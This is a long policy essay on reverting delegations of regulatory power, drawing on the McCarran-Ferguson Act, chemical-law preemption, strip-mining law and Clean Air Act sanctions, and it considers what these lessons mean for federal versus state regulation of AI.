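# Reverting delegation of regulatory authority as a design for AI oversight

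## How a delegation of regulatory power can revert

A reverting delegation is a grant of regulatory power that ends, or gives way to another rule, if the recipient does not use it or uses it inadequately. Versions of it appear in European Union law and in American statutes on coal mining, water pollution, toxic chemicals and insurance. The usual aim is to let one body regulate while keeping some protection against its inaction. This matters for artificial intelligence because legislators are now deciding which level of government should regulate it, and must also decide what happens if that level fails to act.

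An invented example has all the parts of a reverting delegation. A national parliament passes a ferry act that lets each province license the ferries in its own waters, provided that within three years it adopts a licensing code with yearly hull inspections. If the transport minister finds that a province has no such code, the national ferry code applies there from the day the minister publishes the finding.

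Parliament is the grantor here and the province is the grantee. The trigger, the event that ends the grant, is the lack of a code with hull inspections, and the clock is three years. The minister declares failure. The fallback, the regulator or rule that governs afterwards, is the national code.

Small changes in wording can change how a delegation reverts. If the national code applies on the third anniversary in every province without a code, with no finding by anyone, reversion is automatic and anyone can know the date in advance. If the minister "may" apply the national code, reversion is discretionary, and a minister who wants to avoid a dispute with a province can let the date pass. The trigger needs the same care. Anyone can see whether a province has a code, but if the test is whether the code is *adequate*, somebody has to judge, and the province will argue. Drafters can also easily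 forget the fallback. If nobody has written the national code when the three years run out, the ferries have no rules from either level of government.

Other devices can end or suspend a regulator's power. A sunset is a date on which a power expires whether or not anyone has used it. A three-year sunset would end the provinces' power to license ferries even if every province had an excellent code. With a plain revocation, Parliament can take the power back for any reason, but it has to pass a new act. A reverting grant requires no new act because Parliament settled the consequence in advance. An idle province therefore loses the power even if Parliament does nothing more.

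A moratorium bars regulation for a fixed period, with or without a replacement rule. Section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill would have barred American states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls it "barren of substitute oversight". The ten years would have run even if no federal body had acted, so the states could not have recovered their power by pointing to federal neglect.

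### Where the power goes

Delegated power can revert to a higher authority. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a state may run its own program for coal strip mines if the program meets federal minimum standards. If the state submits no such program, the federal government regulates the mines there. In the European Union, power can revert from the European Commission to the legislature that delegated it.

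Regulatory power can also revert downward, to states that a federal law had blocked from using it. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on commercial chemicals, has worked this way since Congress amended it in 2016. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) picks high-priority chemicals and evaluates their risks. Under the current text in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, states lose the power to impose new restrictions on such a chemical on the day the EPA defines the scope of its evaluation. The bar covers only the hazards and uses within that scope. It lifts when the EPA publishes the evaluation or when the EPA's deadline expires, whichever comes first, without any official having to declare a failure. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016), an advocacy group, called this "pause preemption" and put its maximum length at two and a half to three and a half years.

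In 2026 the EPA missed a deadline, which opened more than a dozen chemicals to state regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026). But few states had developed comparable rules for them. An automatic trigger can return power on schedule and still leave a regulatory gap, because the governments that regain it may lack the staff or the will to use it. The return is also provisional. If the EPA later issues a final rule on one of the chemicals, or determines that it poses no unreasonable risk, federal law will again displace most state restrictions within the scope of that decision.

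Sometimes the power goes to no other government, because the legislature has already written into the law what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Such a rule is a statutory default, which lawyers often call a hammer provision. Under the same chemicals statute, for example, a state that wants to act during the pause can apply to the EPA for a waiver, and the EPA has 110 days to decide. If the EPA misses that deadline, the application counts as approved ten days later, and nobody can challenge the approval in court.

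"Delegation" describes many of these arrangements only loosely. Murphy, in *Story of a De-Delegation Petition*, makes this point about the Clean Water Act, where lawyers speak of "de-delegation" when they ask the EPA to take a permit program away from a state. The EPA has its own authority to run the program and may approve a state program that meets the Act's requirements, but it never handed over its permitting power. In other cases, Congress removes a limit on the states. The Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states, also limits how far states may burden that trade, and Congress can remove that limit if it does so in clear words. The 1945 insurance statute relies on this power. When the pause on state chemical rules ends, the states resume a power they already had. "Grantor" and "grantee" are convenient labels for all these cases and don't imply that the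 power legally changed hands.

### Preemption and the ban on commandeering

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a valid federal statute can displace, or preempt, state rules on the same subject. Some statutes expressly preempt state law. Courts also infer preemption, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides inferred preemption into two kinds. Field preemption arises where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room, or where the federal interest clearly dominates. Conflict preemption arises where it is impossible to obey both laws, or where the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. Most American reverting delegations depend on conditional preemption, which applies only while a stated condition holds, for example that a state has no adequate program of its own.

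Congress may displace a state's regulation, but it may not order a state to regulate. The U.S. Supreme Court made this distinction in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Virginia coal producers, supported by the state, had challenged the 1977 mining act, especially its rules requiring operators to restore steep slopes to their approximate original contour. Such land held 95 percent of Virginia's coal reserves. The producers argued that the threat of a federal takeover coerced the state into enforcing rules it did not want. The trial court agreed that the state had "no choice at all", because a state program had to follow the federal standards anyway.

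The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The steep-slope rules bound mine operators, who are private parties, and no state had to enforce them, spend money on them or take part in any way. Congress could also have prohibited all state regulation of strip mining, so the justices saw no reason to find the act suspect for leaving the states a role. The legal argument is hard to fault, but it does not really answer the producers' complaint about pressure. A state that dislikes the standards gets them whichever option it takes, and can choose only who administers them.

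Eleven years later, in *New York v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court found a federal threat against states unlawful. By 1979 only three states had working disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, and they objected to taking other states' waste. A 1980 federal law carried no penalty for states that failed to join regional disposal plans, and by 1985 the only plans with working sites were those built around the same three states. Congress then offered money to states that met a series of deadlines, while states that missed them would pay rising surcharges and could lose access to the existing sites. The Court upheld both of these incentives. Under the harsher provision it struck down, a state that could not provide for its waste by January 1, 1996 would have to take ownership of it if the producer asked, and would be liable for damages if it failed to take possession.

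The justices struck that provision down. Congress had no power to make states take over private waste or to order them to regulate, so it could not make them choose between the two. The justices also gave a broader reason, which is that when the federal government orders a state to regulate, voters may blame state officials for a decision that federal officials made. If the federal government instead preempts the state and regulates companies directly, it does so "in full view of the public" and takes the blame.

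When Congress delegates regulatory power that can revert, it can therefore threaten a state with only a few consequences. It can give the state a choice between regulating to a federal standard and having the federal government regulate the companies instead. The Supreme Court listed the Clean Water Act, the Occupational Safety and Health Act and the main hazardous waste statute among the laws that offer this choice. Congress can also attach conditions to funding, as it did when it withheld highway funds from states that would not adopt its preferred drinking age.

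There may be a further limit. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). It is less clear how much regulation such a scheme needs. In 1978 Congress cut back federal regulation of the airlines and at the same time barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services.

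### When the threat of reversion works

A grantee that wants to regulate needs no threat. The interesting grantee is one that would rather not, perhaps because regulation costs money or annoys a local industry. Let *c* be the cost to it of regulating, *p* the probability that it loses the power if it does nothing, and *L* the loss it would suffer in that case. If it weighs only these, it will regulate when

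*c* < *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

Take a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, in whatever units. The probability of reversion must then exceed 10 percent. At 5 percent the expected loss from idleness is only 5, and the grantee does better to sit still. (The numbers are an illustration and measure no actual program.)

A 10 percent chance of reversion can be hard to reach, because reversion usually requires several things to happen in a row: somebody has to notice the failure, an official has to declare it, and a fallback has to be ready. If each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, just above the threshold. If any one of them has only a 30 percent chance, the probability falls to 7.5 percent, which is too low for the threat to work.

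The inequality also omits the option of regulating for show. Suppose a full program costs 10 and eliminates the risk of reversion, while doing nothing carries a 15 percent chance of reversion and an expected loss of 15, so the condition holds. Now add a token program that costs 2 and cuts the chance of reversion to 3 percent. Its total expected cost is 2 + 3 = 5, half that of the full program, so a grantee that counts only its own costs will choose it. A trigger that checks only whether a program exists encourages this choice.

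Several things can push *p* toward zero. An official who may decline to order reversion often has reasons to do so. The federal government may also lack the capacity to take the work back. Dwyer, in *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, writes that states regulate the environment "only by congressional grace", but that Congress has to share authority with them because it needs their technical staff and other personnel. A state that knows this can discount the threat of reversion. Murphy's own case gives some idea of the odds. In 2008 the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, petitioned the EPA to withdraw Vermont's water permit program or make the state repair it. The petition led to a plan of corrective actions, which the EPA sent Vermont almost five years later, but the state kept its program.

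*L* can also be close to zero, and then no probability of reversion is high enough to make acting worthwhile. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 8, the grantee is better off doing nothing even if reversion is certain. The justices in *New York* described how this can happen when residents would rather spend their state's money on other problems and may choose to let the federal government bear the expense. Such a state saves money by losing the power, and its politicians may even welcome the loss if the rule is unpopular, because federal officials will then answer for it.

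Sometimes the loss falls on somebody other than the grantee. When the EPA misses a chemicals deadline, the agency loses rather little, but manufacturers may face differing state rules. Avoiding those was a main reason they supported the 2016 amendments, according to Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate them (reported in Holland & Knight, 2026). This kind of threat can work only indirectly, if the companies push the agency to finish on time.

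A fallback can also change *c*. When Congress passed the mining act, it found that competition between coal-producing states could undermine their ability to maintain adequate standards. A state that regulates alone risks losing business to a laxer neighbor, and that risk is part of *c*. If federal rules will apply in every state that does not regulate, the neighbor can no longer offer lax rules, so *c* falls for every state.

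For AI, the danger is that a regulator holds authority, leaves it unused and blocks everyone else from acting. Congress could give a federal agency sole authority over the most capable models and preempt state laws on them from the first day. If the agency then wrote no rules, neither level of government would regulate those models. Kolodin (2015), in *Standing to Challenge*, uses the phrase "preemptive regulatory failure" for a related problem, in which preemption weakens the state courts that might have made up for a federal agency's neglect. Glicksman (2007), in *Nothing is Real*, argues that where Congress has chosen not to regulate, it should not preempt state regulation unless that regulation would unfairly harm other states or federal policy works best with no regulation at all. A House draft would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year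 preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would override them while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under a reverting grant, preemption would last only as long as the federal regulator did its job.

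## Insurance and the McCarran-Ferguson Act

In the United States, the states regulate insurance, with federal antitrust law as the fallback. Congress set up this arrangement in the McCarran-Ferguson Act (1945), after a Supreme Court decision cast doubt on the states' power over the industry. The act suspended federal antitrust law for insurance for about three years, then let it apply again wherever a state did not regulate. By 1950 every state had passed laws to prevent this. The courts later decided that states did not have to show much enforcement of those laws to keep federal antitrust law out.

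### How insurance became interstate commerce

Samuel Paul sold fire insurance in Virginia for companies based in New York. A Virginia statute of 1866 required out-of-state insurers to post a bond before they could do business there. Paul met every other condition but did not post the bond, so the state refused him a license. He issued a policy anyway, and Virginia convicted him. On appeal he argued that a New York company selling through a Virginia agent was engaged in interstate commerce, which only Congress could regulate. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). It held that a policy was a contract that took effect when the agent delivered it in Virginia, so the sale was local, not interstate commerce.

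For the next 75 years courts, legislatures and insurers assumed that insurance belonged to the states, according to *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005), an opinion from GAO, the audit office of Congress. During those years fire insurers began setting prices together because competition in quiet years drove premiums below what a bad fire would cost, according to *The Adequacy of State Insurance Rate Regulation* (Kimball and Boyce, 1958). Anyone with a rented office, a few clerks and the minimum capital could start a fire insurance company. The Chicago fire of 1871 and the Boston fire of 1872 ruined scores of companies, and the survivors formed boards and bureaus to fix rates.

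Twenty-three states had banned agreements among insurers to set rates jointly by 1912, but insurers often got around the bans. In Missouri, the man who had set rates for the insurers' association went into business selling rate books, and the companies bought them. Other states, with Kansas among the first in 1909, let insurers set rates jointly but gave an official some power over those rates.

In 1942 the Department of Justice prosecuted one of the rate-setting associations, the South-Eastern Underwriters Association. Its nearly 200 member companies controlled 90 percent of the fire insurance that stock companies sold in six southern states. According to the indictment, they fixed premiums and agents' commissions and used boycotts to force other insurers to comply. The companies argued that under *Paul* insurance was not commerce, so the Sherman Act, the federal ban on agreements in restraint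 of trade, could not apply to it. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by four votes to three, holding that insurance business conducted across state lines was interstate commerce and that Congress had written no exception for it into the Sherman Act.

Insurers had once asked for federal regulation to escape hostile state legislatures, but they dreaded it now that it was close. Companies refused to pay state taxes on their premiums because the ruling made those taxes look like unlawful burdens on interstate commerce, and 41 states unsuccessfully asked the Court to rehear the case. Kimball and Boyce think the states' alarm was exaggerated, because a state may regulate the local side of interstate commerce as long as Congress has not taken over the field. The threat to the taxes was more serious and led to calls for legislation.

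### What section 2(b) provides

Senators McCarran and Ferguson introduced their bill on January 18, 1945, and President Roosevelt signed it on March 9. The House wanted to permanently exempt insurance from the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act, a 1914 statute on mergers and other threats to competition, while the Senate wanted both acts to apply again after a pause. A conference committee of three senators and three representatives started from the House text and added a condition, which became the second half of section 2(b).

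The act begins by subjecting insurers to state regulation and state taxes, and it forbids treating Congress's silence as a barrier to either. This consent resolved the Commerce Clause problem. South Carolina, for example, taxed out-of-state insurers at 3 percent of the premiums from their business there and did not tax local companies in the same way. Donovan reports in *The New Era of Casualty Rate Regulation* that the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the tax in 1946.

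Under the first half of section 2(b), no act of Congress may "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law that regulates insurance, unless the act specifically relates to insurance. GAO calls this "reverse preemption", because a general federal statute gives way to the state law.

The second half contains the trigger. Once the pause ended on June 30, 1948, the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act and the FTC Act would apply to insurers "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State law." The FTC Act created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and bans unfair competition and deceptive practices. The words "to the extent" make reversion partial. If a state regulates fire insurance rates but has no law on automobile rates, federal law returns only for automobile rates, and only in that state.

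The act names no official to declare that a state has failed to regulate. Suppose the government or a private plaintiff sues a group of insurers for fixing rates. The insurers answer that state law regulates the practice, and a judge decides whether it does. Reversion is legally automatic, but nobody can be sure it has happened until somebody sues and a judge rules. Insurers bear that uncertainty even though they cannot control what their state does.

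Section 3 paused the application of federal antitrust law to insurance until January 1, 1948. In July 1947 Congress, on its own initiative, gave the states six more months so that it could study the situation more fully. The section also made an exception for boycotts, coercion and intimidation. The Sherman Act has always applied to these, even during the pause, however thoroughly a state regulates insurance.

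Congress did not have to write a fallback, since the three federal statutes were already in force for other industries and had experienced enforcers. They were an odd substitute for insurance regulation, though, because antitrust law would have banned the rate bureaus without ensuring that insurers charged enough to pay their claims. Kimball and Boyce read the act as showing that Congress preferred real state regulation, then antitrust enforcement, and liked unsupervised price-fixing least.

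The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, calls the result a "contingent delegation of authority" on its page *McCarran-Ferguson Act*. The delegation depends on Congress not legislating about insurance and on the states having their own insurance laws. The harder question was how much a state had to do to count as regulating, which the drafters left open by not defining "regulated".

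Senators noticed the gap at once. During the debate of February 26, 1945, Ferguson said that federal law would not apply where a state had "legislated", and O'Mahoney of Wyoming, another member of the conference committee, pointed out that the bill's word was "regulated". Barkley of Kentucky then asked whether federal law would still apply if a state merely went through the form of legislation and dealt with the field inadequately. McCarran answered, "That is my interpretation." A day later Ferguson and O'Mahoney seemed to think that Congress itself would have to judge the states' performance, and McCarran later wrote that the act did not require state regulation to meet any particular level of strictness.

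Roosevelt took the strict view. When he signed the act, he said that federal law would return except where the states had assumed the responsibility and were "effectively performing" it. Donovan noticed that various journals and textbooks reprinted this statement without the words about effective performance.

### Every state passes a law

By Kimball and Boyce's count, 33 of the 48 states already had some system for regulating insurance rates in 1944. Of the other 15, 12 had only laws against combinations and 3 had no control at all. New York's system was fairly effective and Texas set rates itself, but in some states the system existed only on paper. Kimball and Boyce conclude that insurance rates were still largely uncontrolled in the country as a whole.

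After the act passed, insurers and state commissioners together drafted model laws known as the "All-Industry" bills. Companies could keep setting rates jointly through licensed bureaus, but they had to file the rates with the state. The commissioner could reject any that were excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In many states, a filed rate took effect after a waiting period if the commissioner did nothing. Attorney General Francis Biddle had thought in 1944 that this kind of default approval would not be enough to prevent antitrust law from applying.

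According to GAO, 37 states enacted laws based on the commissioners' model within a year. Donovan found that on January 1, 1948, when the pause was originally due to end, only four states (Idaho, Missouri, Rhode Island and West Virginia) had no specific law on casualty rates, though two more covered only some kinds of policy. Seventeen states had also passed laws on unfair trade practices to displace the FTC. Kimball and Boyce report that by 1950 every state and territory had adopted the All-Industry bill for fire and marine insurance, the one for casualty and surety insurance, or both. GAO dates universal coverage of property and casualty rates to 1951.

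Without a deadline, so many legislatures probably would not have acted within five years. The threat worked partly because it fell on insurers. A state that did nothing would have kept its premium taxes, which other parts of the act protect, but insurers there could have faced prosecution and suits for triple damages over the bureaus they relied on. This gave a well-organized industry a strong interest in getting a state law passed, though not one any stronger than it needed.

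Wisconsin had regulated fire insurance rates since 1917, and in 1947 its insurance commissioner thought the existing law was better than the proposed All-Industry bill. The deputy commissioner drafted an alternative with closer supervision of the bureaus and a formula that would limit profits. The legislature rejected that draft and passed the All-Industry bill with minor changes. Kimball and Boyce concluded that the new law did not basically strengthen the old one.

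Enforcement in Wisconsin came in bursts with local causes. Between 1948 and 1950 the department held a series of rate hearings and ordered substantial revisions, largely because the mayor of Milwaukee wanted cheaper fire insurance for the city. It then did little until late 1955. That year a newspaper campaign against the fire rating bureau coincided with a vacancy in the commissioner's office, and the governor appointed a vigorous replacement who cut fire rates by 11 percent. Automobile insurance got less attention, although its premiums in the state came to about $92 million in 1955, compared with less than $35 million for basic fire coverage. For years the understaffed casualty division had approved automobile rates without public hearings.

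In Utah the federal threat had more effect on the statutes and perhaps less on anything else. The state had no rate regulation before 1947 and, Kimball and Boyce write, adopted it only because the 1945 act forced it to. Over the following decade the insurance department challenged fire rates once, in 1954, after merchants had organized against an increase. Nobody on its staff was trained to check the rating bureau's figures. The state could have afforded to spend more on regulation. In 1955 the department spent about $32,600 in all, while it collected nearly $94,000 in fees and the state took in about $1.7 million in premium taxes.

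Two states are a small sample, and Kimball and Boyce offer them only as examples. They also acknowledge that unregulated rates are not necessarily excessive. But their budget figures suggest that Utah was not unusual. Vermont's insurance department spent about $15,500 on salaries, which could hardly pay for rate experts along with the department's other work. Kimball and Boyce warned in 1958 that the states had not yet secured their authority and that a federal takeover was a real possibility.

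### How the courts read "regulated"

The Supreme Court removed most of that danger later the same year. National Casualty and another company sold health and accident insurance through local agents, who handed out advertising that the FTC considered deceptive. The FTC ordered both companies to stop, even in states that had their own bans on deceptive insurance advertising. It argued that a general ban was too vague to count as regulation until state officials had defined it and applied it in individual cases.

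In *Federal Trade Commission v. National Casualty Co.* (1958), a short unsigned opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC could not regulate insurance advertising in states that had prohibited unfair advertising and set up an administrative scheme to enforce the prohibition. When the FTC filed its complaints, 36 states had adopted the commissioners' model law on unfair practices, and eight more had statutes with essentially the same effect. The Court did not consider how often any of the 44 states had used these laws. It left open whether the result would differ if a state's law were "mere pretense", which the FTC had not argued, but later courts have made little use of that possible exception.

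There is a decent case for this reading, which Kimball and Boyce set out fairly although they lean the other way. If a statute is not enough, a judge has to decide whether the commissioner must also, for example, approve each rate, employ someone who understands rates, or bring a certain number of cases. Insurers would also find it hard to know in advance whether they were breaking federal law, because that would depend on how diligently a state official worked. Federal judges would also have to evaluate state agencies, which Congress, on a generous view of state autonomy, had wanted to avoid.

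The opposing argument is that to regulate something ordinarily means to control it, and passing a statute is only a step toward that. Roosevelt and, at first, McCarran understood the act this way. Kimball and Boyce also doubt that the task would be harder than many that judges perform regularly. A later line of cases supports them. Outside the insurance exemption, private companies can escape antitrust law if they act under a clear state policy and the state actively supervises them. The Congressional Research Service's *Courts Narrow McCarran-Ferguson Antitrust Exemption for "Business of Insurance"* (2009) describes how the Supreme Court applied this test to title insurers in *FTC v. Ticor* (1992). The insurers had filed joint rates for title searches, and in some states the rates counted as approved if nobody objected. The Court refused to treat the mere possibility of supervision as a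 decision by the state.

The more lenient test did not apply in *Ticor* because the FTC did not consider rates for title searches part of the "business of insurance". In other respects the state schemes looked a lot like the ones Biddle had criticized in 1944. Judges evidently can determine whether a regulator has done anything, since they have done so in a related part of the same industry. The strict test does leave companies with some uncertainty, because a state's inactivity can create legal problems for them, as it did for the insurers in *Ticor*.

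Two years after *National Casualty*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited which state's law could displace federal law. Travelers Health Association, a Nebraska company licensed only in Nebraska and Virginia, sold health insurance by mail to residents of every state. Nebraska law prohibited its insurers from deceiving people "in any other state", and the company argued that this prevented the FTC from regulating it anywhere. *Federal Trade Commission v. Travelers Health Association* (1960) rejected that argument, holding that the regulation must come from the state where the deception takes place and has its impact. A main reason given for leaving insurance to the states had been that they were close to the people affected, and Nebraska's regulators were far from policyholders in states such as Florida.

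Writing for the three dissenters, John Marshall Harlan pointed out that *National Casualty* required only that a state law exist, not that it be effective, and he saw no good reason to treat Nebraska's law differently. The dissent has a point about consistency, but the majority's rule is useful. Without it, the state where an industry is based could end federal protection for the whole country by passing one law that it had little reason to enforce.

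Lower courts have mostly followed the lenient reading. GAO concludes that the exemption does not depend on how good a state's scheme is or whether it is effectively enforced. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that a state's scheme need only have jurisdiction over the practice. The Congressional Research Service found one exception, a Florida trial court that in 1982 insisted on some inquiry into whether the state's legislation was adequate and effective.

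Courts have been much stricter about what counts as the "business of insurance". They ask whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it is limited to parties within the insurance industry. Joint rate-setting usually qualifies, while mergers and price agreements with repair shops do not. Judges have kept narrowing the area the states control without considering how well the states regulate it.

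A legislature could therefore meet the condition with a token program, which would weaken the threat of reversion. The condition is still effective at discouraging repeal. The NAIC warns that if a state deregulates part of the industry, federal law applies again, and companies that share loss data could then be violating antitrust law. The threat led states to pass statutes and has helped keep them in place, but it has done little to get them enforced.

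### What Congress changed later

In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from studying the insurance industry unless Congress specifically asks it to, according to the Congressional Research Service. The change left the condition in section 2(b) intact but made failures of state supervision harder to detect. The FTC stood to regain authority over deceptive practices, yet it could no longer open a general inquiry into how insurers behaved under weak state supervision.

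Members of Congress tried several times to make the terms of the antitrust exemption stricter. A 2006 Senate bill would have replaced the existing condition, exempting conduct only if it followed a clear state policy and the state actively supervised it. Bills in both houses in the next Congress would have ended most of the exemption and restored the FTC's power to investigate. None of them became law.

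The Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act of 2020, which President Trump signed in January 2021, took back part of the grant by restoring the antitrust laws for health insurance, including dental insurance, regardless of how well a state regulates it. Insurers may still cooperate on a few technical matters, such as collecting data on past losses and developing optional standard policy forms. Life, property and casualty insurance remain under the 1945 rule. State insurance commissioners opposed the change because they considered it redundant, given existing state protections, and feared it would raise costs.

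This was an ordinary revocation. Nobody had to show that a state had neglected health insurance, and states with excellent regulators lost the exemption too. The revocation suggests that in practice the grant depended more on Congress's continued consent than on the condition written into it.

### Insurers' use of AI

The statutes from the 1940s now govern a good deal of AI, which insurers use to set prices, choose customers and handle claims. In December 2023 the commissioners' association adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and by late 2025 about half the states had issued it, some with changes. Insurers must make sure that decisions involving AI comply with existing law, including the bans on unfair trade practices and unfairly discriminatory rates, but the bulletin adds no new prohibitions. Under the bulletin, they should also keep a written program for managing their AI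 systems, check what they buy from outside suppliers, and have records ready for the regulator.

The 1945 condition probably gives states no reason to go even this far. Every state eventually adopted the commissioners' 1947 model law on unfair practices, and under *National Casualty* a general ban with an enforcement scheme is enough to keep the FTC out. Such a ban presumably covers an unfair decision whether a clerk or a model makes it. A state that has never examined an insurer's pricing model would then be as secure against FTC regulation as one that examines them every year.

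The act protects states that choose to regulate. The executive order of December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws, has little force against their insurance rules. Under Section 2(b), only an act of Congress that specifically relates to insurance can override those rules, and an executive order is not an act of Congress. The general statutes an agency might rely on, including the FTC Act, do not specifically relate to insurance either. If the government claimed that a state's insurance rules burdened interstate commerce, it would have to overcome Congress's 1945 consent to state regulation of insurance.

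The first half of section 2(b) protects only laws that a state enacts to regulate insurance, so a general AI statute that binds employers, banks and insurers alike has a weaker claim to protection. Companies that develop AI models and sell them to insurers are also mostly outside the arrangement. GAO reports that courts since the late 1970s have not treated insurers' deals with suppliers of other goods and services as the business of insurance. A commissioner can ask an insurer what a purchased model does and how the insurer tested it, but has much less power over the model's developer.

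## Clean Air Act plans and the federal duty to step in

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, makes the EPA responsible for declaring that a state has failed to regulate, a job the insurance statute of 1945 gave to no official. The agency must check each state's plan for meeting federal air standards, announce when a plan is missing or inadequate, and write a federal plan if the state does not fix the problem. Most of these steps have deadlines, and anyone can sue the agency for missing one. Even so, the EPA has often announced failures a year or more late, and it never issued some of the federal plans it was required to write.

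### From air standard to federal plan

The EPA first sets a national limit on a pollutant. In June 2010, for example, it limited sulfur dioxide to 75 parts per billion, measured over one hour. The agency then identifies the areas that exceed the limit, which the Act calls nonattainment areas. A state with such an area must submit a state implementation plan, a set of enforceable rules with calculations showing that the rules will bring the area within the limit by a fixed date. For sulfur dioxide, the state has 18 months to submit the plan.

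Within six months of the due date, the EPA must determine whether the state has submitted a complete plan. If it has not, the agency publishes a finding of failure to submit. If the plan is complete, the agency reviews its substance and approves or disapproves it, in whole or in part. A finding of failure or a disapproval starts the clocks for two sanctions on the state and for a federal plan.

Even without sanctions, a company that wants to build or expand a major plant in a nonattainment area must offset the new pollution with cuts elsewhere in the area. After 18 months, the first sanction requires two tons of cuts for every ton added. Six months later, the area also loses federal money and approvals for many highway projects, though *Title 42* of the U.S. Code exempts safety projects, public transit, bus lanes and various measures to reduce driving. The statute lets the EPA choose which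 sanction comes first, but an agency rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, puts offsets before highways. If the EPA finds that a state has not acted in good faith, both sanctions apply at 18 months.

The EPA must issue a federal implementation plan within 24 months unless it has approved a plan from the state by then. The agency has no choice in this, whereas it can decline to take a water permit program away from a state.

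The Congressional Research Service's *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations* explains that a state faces sanctions for failing to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, not for failing to meet the air standard. A state can therefore trigger sanctions while its air is improving, or avoid them while its air is bad. After a finding of failure to submit, a state can stop the sanctions by submitting a plan that has all the required parts. Such a plan can hold off sanctions for years even if it does not work, but the EPA's duty to write its own plan ends only when it approves the state's.

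### Two copper smelters in Arizona

The main source of sulfur dioxide in Miami, Arizona, is a copper smelter run by the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. The area had until October 4, 2018 to meet the 2010 sulfur dioxide limit and did not. The statute required the EPA to announce this within six months, but the agency did not do so until January 31, 2022. Arizona then had a year to submit a revised plan and missed that deadline too. The EPA had until the end of July 2023 to issue a finding of failure to submit.

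The EPA issued its *Findings of Failure To Submit State Implementation Plan Revisions for Nonattainment Areas* (2024) on August 16, 2024. The findings covered Miami and one area each in Louisiana, New York and Virginia. The delay over New York's plan had reached a federal court that April. The deadlines for sanctions and a federal plan began running on September 16, 2024. The offset sanction took effect in Miami and in part of St. Lawrence County, New York, on March 16, 2026. The highway sanction and the EPA's deadline for a federal plan both fell on September 16, 2026, almost eight years after Miami's air should have met the standard.

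The threat seems to prompt states to act. In April 2026, a month after the offset sanction took effect, the Arizona Department of Environmental Quality (ADEQ) was still writing new rules for the smelter. ADEQ's *State Implementation Plan Rules for Specific Locations* (2026) lists three reasons for the rules, which are preventing both sanctions, preventing a federal plan and protecting public health. Louisiana and Virginia appear to have responded sooner, since the EPA no longer listed open clocks for them in May 2026.

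The EPA can reject parts of a state's plan even after declaring it complete, as it did for Hayden, another Arizona smelter town. The EPA's *Air Plan Approval; Arizona; Attainment Plan for the Hayden SO2 Nonattainment Area* (2026) gives the history. The plan was due in April 2015. The agency found it missing in March 2016, and Arizona submitted one a year later. The EPA's letters declaring the plan complete stopped the sanctions clocks in 2017, but in November 2020 the agency rejected central parts of it. One reason was that the state's rule for the smelter set no numerical limit on fugitive emissions (gas that escapes without going up a stack), although the plan's calculations had assumed a particular level of them.

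The disapproval set new deadlines, and both sanctions took effect in 2022. Arizona submitted another plan in 2023 and added stricter smelter rules in December 2025. The EPA proposed to approve the package in March 2026, and ADEQ said the final decision was still pending.

The 2016 finding had also obliged the EPA to write a federal plan for Hayden within two years, and the 2020 disapproval created a second deadline in December 2022. The agency's own history of the case mentions the duty but no federal plan. The EPA's *About Air Quality Implementation Plans*, last updated in December 2024, lists 11 federal plans, and the only one in Arizona is for a power plant, the Navajo Generating Station. (The list is incomplete, since it leaves out many of the states in the cross-state programs described below.)

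Neither sanction puts direct pressure on an existing smelter that keeps operating unchanged. The offset rule makes it harder for companies to build or expand, and the highway sanction falls on the state and its drivers. A small mining town may have few new factories or large road projects to lose. The loss that should make a state act, *L* in the earlier inequality, can therefore be quite small for the people best placed to fix the problem.

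### How many clocks are running

On May 22, 2026, the EPA's *Status of Active Sanction Clocks under the Clean Air Act* (2026) listed 30 open entries, some for the same area.

| Status of the sanctions | Entries | Where |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | 7 | Hayden (2 entries) and Miami, Arizona; St. Lawrence County, New York; Pennsylvania; South Dakota; West Virginia |
| Clock running | 3 | San Diego County; the Phoenix area (2 entries) |
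| Stayed or deferred | 20 | 13 in California, 2 each in Colorado, New York or Guam combined, and Texas, 1 in Michigan |

Colorado and Texas each had two of the stayed or deferred entries, and Guam, Michigan and New York had one each. In six of the 20 cases, the EPA spared the area sanctions because its air now met the relevant standard. That seems sensible, since the plan exists to clean the air. In most of the others, the agency had proposed to approve a correction and suspended the sanctions in the meantime. These suspensions can last a long time. The EPA issued an "interim" deferral for the Sacramento area in May 2011, and 15 years later the entry was still open for part of that area.

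The count fell slightly in June 2026, when the EPA withdrew its finding against South Dakota and most of its finding against West Virginia. If nothing else changed, six entries covering five areas remained in effect.

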